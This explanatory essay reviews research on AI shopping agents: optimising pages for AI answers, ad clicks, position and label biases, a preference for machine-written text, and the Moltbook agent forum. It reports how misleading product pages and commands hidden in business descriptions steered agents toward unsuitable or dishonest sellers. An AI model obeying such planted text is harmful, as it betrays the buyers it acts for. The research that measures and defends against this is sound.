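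*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that publishers offer a second version of every page in a new format for agents. This version would leave out menus, layout and advertising slots, and state who wrote the text and the price of reading it. It would need an estimated 67.6% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) than an ordinary page. The human version would remain, at least for a transition period.

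### Writing to be quoted

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing a page so that AI answers make more use of it. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2023 paper. They tried making the text sound more authoritative, adding statistics and citations, smoothing the prose and using rarer words. They then measured how many words the AI's answer devoted to the page. They used about 1,000 questions with five websites for each, and applied each method to only one website at a time.

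The methods did much worse in a broader test. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) used more than 1,900 queries about subjects such as retail products, video games and news, and found most of the methods largely ineffective. A page gained far more by appearing earlier in the list of documents that the model received, which is what ordinary search engine optimisation tries to achieve. The methods' gains also shrank as more competing pages used the same method, since only one page can be cited first.

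Sellers can also ask a chatbot to rewrite their product descriptions. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,000 shopping requests, each matched with ten Amazon listings. A language model rewrote one listing, and the study checked whether five other models, acting as shopping assistants, ranked it higher. GPT-5's rewrites moved a product up by about half a place on average, while GPT-4o-mini's moved it down by a third of a place. Fifteen sets of more specific instructions, such as adding an FAQ or using technical terms, mostly did no better than a one-sentence request. Gains were much larger when software repeatedly revised the instructions in response to the rankings.

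Chen and Koudas looked at live systems instead. They collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, mostly about home internet in the United States. The table shows how four commonly recommended features were related to citations in that market.

| Feature of the page | Difference in citations, comparing pages across websites | Difference in citations, comparing pages of the same website |
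|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| schema.org labels | +7.5% | −5.3% |

All four features seem to help in comparisons across websites, but none has a statistically significant effect within a website. The most-cited websites use these features more. FAQ blocks, for example, appear on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and on 23% in the least-cited quarter. Labelled data may still be useful to an agent that needs an exact price to buy something, but the study did not test this.

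Pages that closely matched the questions people asked got more citations. Within the same website, a page whose best paragraph matched those questions better by one standard deviation had 15.5% more citations. If runners ask which shoes suit wide feet, a publisher could therefore write a paragraph that answers this question, which would also help human readers.

But publishers have limited control over the result. Page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages of the same website, whereas 32% depended on which pages its search had retrieved. ChatGPT rewrites each question into new searches every time, and the results rarely coincide with Google's or Bing's. Its favourites also change quickly. Only 14% of the variation within websites was still shared between two-week periods ten weeks apart. A guide to wide shoes could therefore lose its citations while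 runners were as interested in the subject as ever. (The study used small, cheap models, so the versions that most people use may behave differently.)

### Misleading text

False claims can have much larger effects than changes of style. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 600 shopping requests, each with a shortlist of products and pages about them, and rewrote one page to promote a product that suited the shopper poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most robust of the models, put that product in its top three in 4.6% of cases when the rewrite was truthful and 72.6% when it was misleading. With the misleading text, the model's first choice failed to meet at least one of the shopper's firm requirements 73.4% of the time, up from 23.0%.

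The best defence was to make the model check important claims against the other pages before ranking anything. For Qwen3.6-27B, this cut the rate at which the unsuitable product reached the top three from 78.3% to 39.1%. With a truthful rewrite, the rate was 8.1%.

Bagga and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. When they asked their models to flag descriptions that looked manipulative, obvious tricks hurt sellers, and the remaining gains reflected better descriptions. But in *SafeGEO*, a warning in the prompt lowered the unsuitable product's success rate by at most 15.1 percentage points. Many of its misleading pages looked like ordinary buyers' guides or comparison notes, so the model had to notice that a claim was false, not just that the writing was pushy. *SafeGEO* also gave the models these pages directly, so its results do not show how often an agent searching the web would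 find one.

It is hard to say which optimisation method works best. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* that some studies let a method add only a short passage, while others let it rewrite the whole page. A method may score higher because it was allowed to change more.

### Do agents respond to advertisements?

Retailers have a lot of money at stake because they earn much higher profit margins on advertisements than on goods, according to Marketplace's *AI shopping agents are shifting the retail advertising landscape* (2026). An agent that requests only a page's HTML may never load the advertisements, as Pattison and colleagues note. This gives a shop like Amazon a reason to keep agents out.

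Agents that see advertisements often click on them. In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a hotel-booking website with a banner and sponsored listings, and had each agent attempt ten tasks, such as booking a romantic holiday, ten times each. Over 100 runs per agent, those based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked the banner 59 times, and one based on Gemini 2.0 Flash clicked it 29 times. When the researchers turned the banner's text into an image, GPT-4o's clicks fell to 18, but Gemini's rose to 47.

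The agents still followed clear instructions, choosing the hotel at €139 a night in 90% to 100% of runs when the task asked for a cheap or the cheapest holiday. The banner had more influence when the request was less specific, such as one for a "romantic" holiday. The study used models that are now old, and it had no version of the website without advertisements. Because the advertised hotel suited many of the tasks, some agents might have booked it anyway.

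An advertisement's position and code may matter more to an agent than its looks. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) compares designing for agents to making a website accessible to disabled people, because both depend on clear labels in the code. Agents that read a page's code from top to bottom may stop at the first item that satisfies the request and miss an advertisement further down. OpenAI's Operator did not click the banners at the side of the page.

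Katherine Black of the consulting firm Kearney told Marketplace that advertisers might end up bidding to offer the lowest price. That could be good for buyers. If a shoe shop pays 50 cents a click and one click in twenty leads to a sale, it spends $10 on advertising for each pair it sells. It could take that $10 off the price instead if a lower price would persuade agents.

Advertising inside agents' tools is still rare. Pouryousef and colleagues found signs of it on 579 of the 101,363 open MCP addresses, or 0.57%. They identified 173 advertising networks for agents, but 107 serve only chat apps and similar programs, where a person may still see the advertisement. Of the 226 tool servers that returned advertisements in their tests, about half inserted the advertisements themselves, mostly as links that earn a commission. They could not test servers that require a login, so the true number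 is probably higher.

Asking how to buy something often produced different paid links than just naming it. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements carried a "sponsored" label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. The researchers cite earlier experiments which found that such a label makes agents less likely to choose an item, so sellers who disclose their advertising may lose business. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a standard label for each paid item, which the user's app would display regardless of what the model wrote.

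### Advertisements that an agent passes on

Advertisers might still pay for the attention of a runner who reads an assistant's answer. Bandara and colleagues suggest that publishers attach a machine-readable advertisement to each page. The assistant would use the page to write its answer and pass on the advertisement, the app would show it to the runner, and the publisher would get the money. A guide to wide shoes could then earn money from a reader who never visited it.

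The company that runs the assistant has little reason to carry publishers' advertisements, because it can sell the same space itself. OpenAI already shows its own advertisements below ChatGPT's answers. Bandara and colleagues suggest two possible solutions but leave the problem open. A rule could require assistants to carry publishers' advertisements, much as some broadcasting rules require television services to carry certain channels. Alternatively, publishers and AI companies could agree to share the revenue.

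Even an assistant that passed on publishers' advertisements could not show them all. If it read ten pages with four advertisements each, it would have 40 to fit around a one-paragraph answer. The AI company would probably choose which ones to show, which would give it control over much of the publishers' income. Publishers would also need a way to check that a person had seen the advertisements.

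### Charging for crawling

Publishers can instead charge the machine. Bandara and colleagues report that in July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers unless a website allowed them, and introduced a system to charge them for each crawl. They propose charging by the token, as AI companies do when they sell access to their models. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could negotiate with creators and make very small payments for what they read.

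In their sample page, Bandara and colleagues use a price of $2.50 per million tokens. If the guide to wide shoes contains 2,000 tokens, one reading would cost:

2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $2.50 = $0.005

In the earlier example, a human visit earned the guide 2 cents from advertising, so four paid readings would replace the revenue from one lost visit. If the guide lost 19,000 of its 50,000 monthly visits to AI summaries, the publisher would need 76,000 paid readings a month to make up the difference. The sample price is illustrative, and a publisher with rarer material could charge more.

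Who pays also affects how much readers' interests steer what publishers produce. If an assistant fetches a publisher's shoe guide each time a runner asks about wide shoes, the fees rise and fall with runners' interest, and the publisher recovers some of the information it lost when readers stopped clicking. Fees from a training crawler depend instead on what an AI company wants for its models. In Cloudflare's October data, training crawlers made about eleven times as many page requests as user-triggered fetchers, so for now crawl fees might follow AI companies' demand more than readers'. Charging by the token would also reward publishers for making their pages longer.

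### A model of the seller's choice

Suppose the shoe company can spend a dollar on either making a better shoe or writing text that persuades agents. In this invented example, spending it on the shoe adds two sales if all the buyers are people but only one if they are all agents, because these agents are worse at noticing quality. Spending it on the text adds no sales if the buyers are all people and three if they are all agents.

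If agents make a share *s* of purchases, the extra sales per dollar are:

better shoe: 2 × (1 − *s*) + 1 × *s* = 2 − *s*

text for agents: 0 × (1 − *s*) + 3 × *s* = 3*s*

| Agents' share of purchases | Extra sales from a better shoe | Extra sales from text for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 |

The two are equal at *s* = 1/2. The company should spend its dollar on the shoe when *s* is below 1/2 and on the text when it is above. The switch is sudden, even though the agents' share may have grown slowly and no agent has become worse.

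The result can be different if agents are better than people at judging shoes. Suppose a dollar spent on the shoe adds three sales to agents. It then adds 2 + *s* sales overall, which is more than 3*s* for every share below 100%, so the company never has a reason to switch. If the dollar added only 2.5 sales to agents, which is still more than it adds to people, the company would switch at 80%. The company has a reason to switch only if agents respond more to the text about the shoe than to the shoe itself.

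Bain puts agents' current share of online spending at 0.2%, far below any of these switching points. At that share, text for agents would have to add about 1,000 sales per dollar to be worth it. Companies still spend money on it, partly because many people who do their own buying now get their shortlist from an AI. For these companies, *s* should include those buyers to the extent that the AI decides what they see. Rewriting a page is also cheap, so spending the first few cents may pay off even when spending a whole dollar would not.

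The model also assumes that clever wording has no effect on people, though it can sway them too. If the same text brought in one more sale per dollar from people, the company would switch at one third instead of one half.

However, Puerto and colleagues found that optimisation loses value when everyone does it. At an agent share of 75%, the optimised text stops being the better choice once rivals have reduced its effect on agents from 3 sales per dollar to about 1.7. Sellers might still pay for it to avoid falling behind, and then buyers would get neither better shoes nor better recommendations.

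The experiments suggest that honest rewriting gives a seller only a small advantage, while false claims can give a large one if the agent doesn't check them. None of the experiments measured sales, so their results can't be used as the model's numbers, but they do suggest that AI companies can change the agent share at which a seller switches. Checking claims halved the success of misleading pages with Qwen. If it also halved the effect of the text on agents, from 3 sales to 1.5, the shoe company would switch at an agent share of 80% instead of 50%.

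## Do AI agents choose what the people behind them would choose?

AI agents usually follow clear instructions, but when an instruction leaves several products to choose from, their choice often depends on things the buyer never mentioned, such as a product's position on the page or a "best seller" label. This affects how much influence buyers keep over a market when they delegate their shopping. If agents buy whatever shoes are in the top row instead of the ones runners would have bought, a shop's sales reflect the agents' habits rather than what runners like, and a shop that responds to its sales is responding to those habits.

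### What a faithful choice requires

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) write that people want an agent to be capable, to know their preferences and to act on them faithfully. An agent can get someone's preferences wrong because it misreads what they said or because they could not state every preference. Nobody could rank the whole Netflix catalogue, for example. Better models should misread people less often, but people may find it just as hard to say what they want.

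Models can infer some preferences that people haven't stated. In one study that Shahidi and colleagues describe, people who do paid research tasks wrote down which tasks they liked. One refused to record audio, and a model could reasonably infer that this person would also dislike recording video.

Some results are also hard for a machine to check. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that an agent can check a battery's voltage but not whether a novel will move its reader. Running shoes fall in between, since an agent can check the price and listed width but not whether the shoes pinch. Abdollahpouri and colleagues also note that mistakes matter less when a purchase is cheap or easy to reverse.

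### Choosing from a shop's page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They used real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and asked agents to buy one item for a typical person with no particular requirements. In 500 trials per category, they shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. Because these changes were random, any consistent effect they had on the agents' choices must be separate from the quality of the products.

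They estimated a score *U* for each product by adding up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. The chance that an agent chooses product *j* is then

exp(*U*ⱼ) ÷ (the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products)

The table shows, based on their estimates, how often each model would choose the product in each position if all eight products were identical. If position made no difference, each position would get 12.5% of the choices.

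| Model | Best place | Chance there | Worst place | Chance there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models favoured the top row but disagreed about the columns, so no single position on the page is best for every agent. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect. It also persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of product data, which suggests that feeds built for machines will not remove it.

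Labels also affected which products the agents chose. With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label multiplied a product's odds of selection by about 2.9, which would raise a 10% chance to 24%. The same label would raise a 10% chance to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label would lower a 10% chance to between 8% and 9%.

The agents did much better with specific requests. When Allouah and colleagues asked for a certain colour or brand, or for something within a budget, the newest models they tested almost never failed. But agents sometimes missed an obviously better deal they hadn't been told to look for. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 chose a more expensive one about 9% of the time.

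The models also produced different bestsellers. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it in about 25%. Some stapler brands got no sales. If agents did all the shopping, a watch's popularity would depend partly on which company's AI its buyers used.

Sellers can exploit such habits. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

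### Comparing agents with human shoppers

People are also biased shoppers who tend to choose brands they know and products near the top of a list. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) mentions that people tend to look at the centre of a scene they view head-on. People also judge a product by what stands next to it. When the retailer Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker, sales of its existing model rose, although its price and quality had not changed.

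*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people directly by giving 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products. Each agent had two product pages open in a browser and had to put the better product in the cart. In some trials, the researchers added a sentence to one page saying, for example, that the product was a best seller or a top pick of the review site Wirecutter. The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to the chance of choosing a product.

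| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

The agents responded to the same things as people, but usually much more strongly. The human figures are uncertain because they come from only 30 participants, and only the effect of the added sentence was statistically significant. Cherep and colleagues cite larger studies of light persuasion that typically report single-digit effects. They also cite one in which the first of two items gained about 30%, so the effect of order on people is not always small.

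A strong response to ratings is not necessarily a mistake, since many buyers who give no other instruction would want the better-rated product. The small human averages may also hide strong individual preferences. If one runner always buys the cheapest shoes and another distrusts them, their preferences partly cancel out in the average. An agent that applied one rule to both runners would serve one of them badly.

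Agents can avoid this problem if users say what they want. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user did not trust experts, expert recommendations lost nearly all their influence. When told that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents followed them almost every time. Stated preferences therefore affect what agents buy, but agents tend to treat them as all-or-nothing. A runner who mentions a tight budget might get the cheapest pair of shoes even if she would gladly have paid $5 more for a better one.

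In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more a seller could charge for a product by adding a sales claim. They showed a model two equally good products, added a claim to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the claims looked equally strong when prices were equal, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increase that cancelled them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For a $100 pair of shoes, the weakest of the six would let a seller charge $1.60 more and the strongest $21.40 more.

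Part of that premium may be reasonable, because a product that 10,000 people bought is probably not terrible. But a seller can write the sentence even if it is false.

### When a faithful agent would beat the shopper

An AI agent that copied a person's choices exactly would also copy her mistakes. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) model this problem mathematically with three products of high, middle and low quality. Buyers in the model give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out.

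Suppose a shop offers only the best and the worst of three pairs of shoes, and a runner buys the best. An assistant then finds the middle pair on another website and shows her the two that suit her most, the best and the middle pair. The best pair is still right for her, and competition has made it cheaper, but its higher price stands out next to a pair that is almost as good. She switches to the middle pair and ends up worse off, even though the assistant ranked the shoes correctly, because she loses more in quality than she saves in money.

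An agent that bought directly would avoid this mistake. But sellers in the model know how buyers choose and set prices accordingly. When people undervalue quality, sellers can't charge much extra for good shoes. An agent that gives quality its full value removes that limit, so prices can rise. Guo and colleagues find that buyers as a group can therefore gain or lose from delegation, even to a perfect agent, depending on which products the platform sells and how prices change.

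### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied markets with agents on both sides. In the simulation, run at Microsoft, buyers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked them questions, received offers and paid. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. The customer's gain was the value of the meal minus its price, and the value was twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $12 on average and the agent paid $10, the customer gained $14. If the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating she wanted, the meal was worth nothing and she lost $10.

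When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models in this study contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, although agents could in theory compare thousands of shops for each purchase.

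The agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues calculate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The customer loses nothing if all the offers are equally good. But an agent that never waits would miss a better offer that came later, and restaurants in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving their food.

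The models varied widely in how well they resisted manipulation. Some restaurants in the simulation claimed fake awards, warned of food poisoning at their rivals, or hid commands to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of this. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

### Would anyone notice a worse agent?

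Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and got $100 to spend. The agents then haggled on Slack, and nobody could intervene. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

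One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had matched his taste perfectly but not his needs.

The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. An Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

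People hardly noticed the difference. They gave Opus's deals an average rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

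This weakens one way people correct their agents. A runner will return shoes that pinch, but she may never find out that another agent would have paid $10 less for them. Instructions did not make up for a weaker model either. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices. However, the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and they might have watched more closely if they had been spending their own money with strangers.

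People can also be content with a choice that an advertiser influenced. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested shopping assistants that helped people pick an eBook, in two experiments with 2,012 participants. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), assistants that actively promoted randomly selected "sponsored" books made people choose those books much more often than ordinary search placement did. Yet when the researchers offered people a choice between keeping the book and taking $1, they found no significant drop in how people valued their books. This test would probably miss small losses, however.

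### Do models prefer text written by models?

The way an item is described can affect an agent's choice as much as the item itself. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers showed each pair twice, swapping the two texts to reduce the effect of order. They also asked 13 research assistants to choose, without telling them which descriptions a model had written.

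The table shows how often each group chose the item with the machine-written description.

| Item | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text | People, GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is largest for products. If it holds in real shops, a seller who writes well for people could lose sales to one who has a chatbot write the product description. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for what people would have to pay for AI writing help to get equal treatment.

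Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the models may be responding to a style of writing without recognising that another model wrote it. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accept that this is possible but argue that the harm would be the same, because style is poor evidence of a product's quality. They define the bias as the amount by which models prefer machine-written text more than people do.

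That definition depends on a good measure of people's preferences, but only six assistants judged each kind of item. Other studies found people more favourable to AI-assisted text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had improved, mostly because they were clearer and more exciting. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants chose an AI-edited abstract, compared with 27% to 28% each for abstracts written entirely by people or entirely by AI. But participants who did not know which abstract was which showed no significant preference. A larger human sample might therefore narrow the gap for papers. The effect for products is harder to predict because both studies are about science.

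A model does not seem to favour its own writing in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text was about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The paper's author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so has a commercial interest in the question. A shared taste could let sellers appeal to every agent with a single text.

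The preference can also affect which pages an agent sees. Some search software ranks machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) explains this as a shortcut the software learns when surface features of a text happen to predict relevance in its training examples. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also links the preference to training. If training is the cause, different training could reduce the preference. Graphite found that AI-generated articles ranked lower than human ones on Google, so large search engines may not have the same preference.

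### Which biases have shrunk?

Newer models make fewer simple mistakes. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, when one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. GPT-4.1 failed about 9% of the time with small discounts.

Position effects have shrunk in some tests. In the study by Cherep and colleagues, GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 showed no significant order effect when products were equally rated, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product it saw. In Bansal and colleagues' search lists, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about evenly among three identical businesses. But GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top left corner of the mock shop's page, so a model that looks unbiased in one setting can be biased in another.

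Other habits have not clearly weakened. GPT-5 responded to ratings more strongly than GPT-4o did. When ratings and prices were equal, a sentence of praise raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 53 percentage points, compared with 62 for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted fake awards but in some conditions accepted the first offer every time. False product claims also misled newer models in the 2026 *SafeGEO* experiments.

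These comparisons largely leave out the agents people use now. None of the bias experiments described here tested Muse or Grok, which placed 72% of the agent orders Forter counted in one week of November 2026. The audit by Buecheler and colleagues is from October 2026 but used GPT-4o as its main model, and *A Shared Taste* only reanalysed old choices. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the newest models can recognise machine writing from a single text, but this does not settle whether they still prefer it when they shop.

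### When millions of buyers share a model

Individual shoppers have different quirks, so these partly cancel out in a large market. Quirks that most people share, such as favouring the top of a page, don't cancel out, and neither do the quirks of a model that shops for millions of people.

Suppose that a million runners each buy one of two equally good pairs of shoes, A and B. If they choose for themselves and have no overall preference, each pair sells about 500,000, and chance will rarely change that by more than 1,000. Now let agents do all the buying. Half the runners use model X, which picks A 60% of the time because it likes the wording of the listing. Another 30% use model Y, which picks A half the time, and 20% use model Z, which picks A 45% of the time. The sales of A are

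500,000 × 0.60 + 300,000 × 0.50 + 200,000 × 0.45 = 540,000

Then an update makes model X pick A only 40% of the time:

500,000 × 0.40 + 300,000 × 0.50 + 200,000 × 0.45 = 440,000

Shoe A loses 100,000 sales, nearly a fifth of its total, even though the shoes and what runners want haven't changed. Its maker might redesign a perfectly good shoe. Something similar happened in the mock shop, where an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash made it favor the top row instead of the bottom, shifting sales between products.

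More buyers would not smooth out such swings. If *n* buyers are each as likely to choose A as B, and the correlation between any two buyers' choices is *ρ*, the standard deviation of A's market share is

0.5 × √(1/*n* + *ρ* × (1 − 1/*n*))

For a million independent buyers, *ρ* is 0 and the result is 0.05 percentage points. Suppose instead that they all use model X, and that its next version is equally likely to lean 10 points towards A or 10 points towards B. Then *ρ* is 0.1² ÷ 0.5² = 0.04 and the result is 10 points, whether there are a million buyers or a billion.

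There is some evidence that agents' choices are more alike than people's. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents simulating human customers made the same choices as one another 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the people they simulated. Competition between AI companies reduces this similarity because models with different habits partly offset one another, but Muse alone placed more than half of the agent orders that Forter counted. Agents' choices are also less alike when buyers state their own preferences.

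If agents in the example bought only 0.2% of the shoes, in line with Bain's estimate of their current share of online spending, the update to model X would shift about 200 sales out of a million, well within ordinary chance variation. If they bought a quarter, the share of purchasing decisions that Gartner expects machines to make by 2030, the same update would shift 25,000.

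## Does any online activity run with no person at either end?

Some online activity runs for days or months without anybody reading, choosing or approving anything. The best-documented cases are loops in which programs respond to or pay one another. A person or company started every one of these loops, and somebody usually gains from them, so human goals explain them even when nobody is watching. The main exception, in which nobody gained, is still the pair of programs that raised the price of a book about flies to $23.7 million in 2011.

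### Two pricing rules and a book

Both booksellers wanted to make money from *The Making of a Fly*, but neither gained from the loop. Michael Eisen's post, which the technology site Gizmodo republished, gives enough prices to check how it worked. When a researcher in his lab found the listing, the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91. The sellers' two multipliers then give:

$1,730,046 × 1.270589 ≈ $2,198,177 (dearer copy)

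$2,198,177 × 0.9983 ≈ $2,194,440 (cheaper copy)

$2,194,440 × 1.270589 ≈ $2,788,232 (dearer copy)

$2,788,232 × 0.9983 ≈ $2,783,492 (cheaper copy)

$2,783,492 × 1.270589 ≈ $3,536,674 (dearer copy)

By the end of the next day Eisen saw a price of $3,536,675.57, less than two dollars away.

Prices spiral upwards in this way whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. One seller undercut the other by only 0.17%, so any markup above about 0.17% by the other would have been enough. Neither seller had to do anything strange except forget to set a maximum price. The two rules would have taken about 51 days to reach the peak from $106.23, the price to which one seller eventually reset its copy.

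The rising price drove away buyers, the people most likely to notice it. A downward spiral would probably have ended sooner, because a very cheap book attracts buyers. The programs also cost almost nothing to run, so expense gave nobody a reason to stop them. The price peaked on 18 April 2011 and collapsed the next day, when somebody looked at it. Eisen thought his lab could not have stumbled on the only example.

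### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, the agents seemed to have founded a religion based on crustaceans and written manifestos against humanity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users "in the interaction loop".

However, many people owned agents on Moltbook. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes finding the site's database open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Owners could register any number of agents with a simple program. Moltbook also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as agents themselves.

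Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the activity people had prompted. Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while posts prompted by its owner interrupt that pattern. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3.

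Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human prompting. None of the six phenomena that made Moltbook famous began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts that posted within fractions of a second of one another wrote 32% of all comments.

A security shutdown tested the method. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and every owner had to log their agents in again afterwards. If agents with irregular timing had attentive owners, they should have come back first. As expected, 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site came back had irregular timing.

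The percentages are still rough. An unreliable server could also make an agent post irregularly, and Li found no link between timing and signs of human influence in the text, such as promotional language. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) more cautiously argues that public traces alone cannot show how much people prompted the agents.

Even a perfectly regular agent had a person behind it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners wrote files setting out their agents' beliefs, personality and rules for posting, although some gave their agents a lot of freedom. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), many agents also worked as personal assistants or coders. Moltbook was a sideline for the owners of these agents.

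The agents did produce some patterns of their own. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. A few posts got most of the attention, and interest in them faded with time, much as on human sites. But comments rarely led to further conversation. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and an agent that received a comment hardly ever commented in return.

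People gained from Moltbook mainly because other people were watching it. The forum fascinated people because it seemed to exclude them. Li cites an investigation that traced several of the most famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed. One cryptocurrency rose 1,800% on the idea that the machines had become sentient. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to buy the site on 10 March 2026. The site became part of Meta's plans to sell agents to people, and the news agency AP quotes Meta's hope that it would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses".

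### Payments between programs

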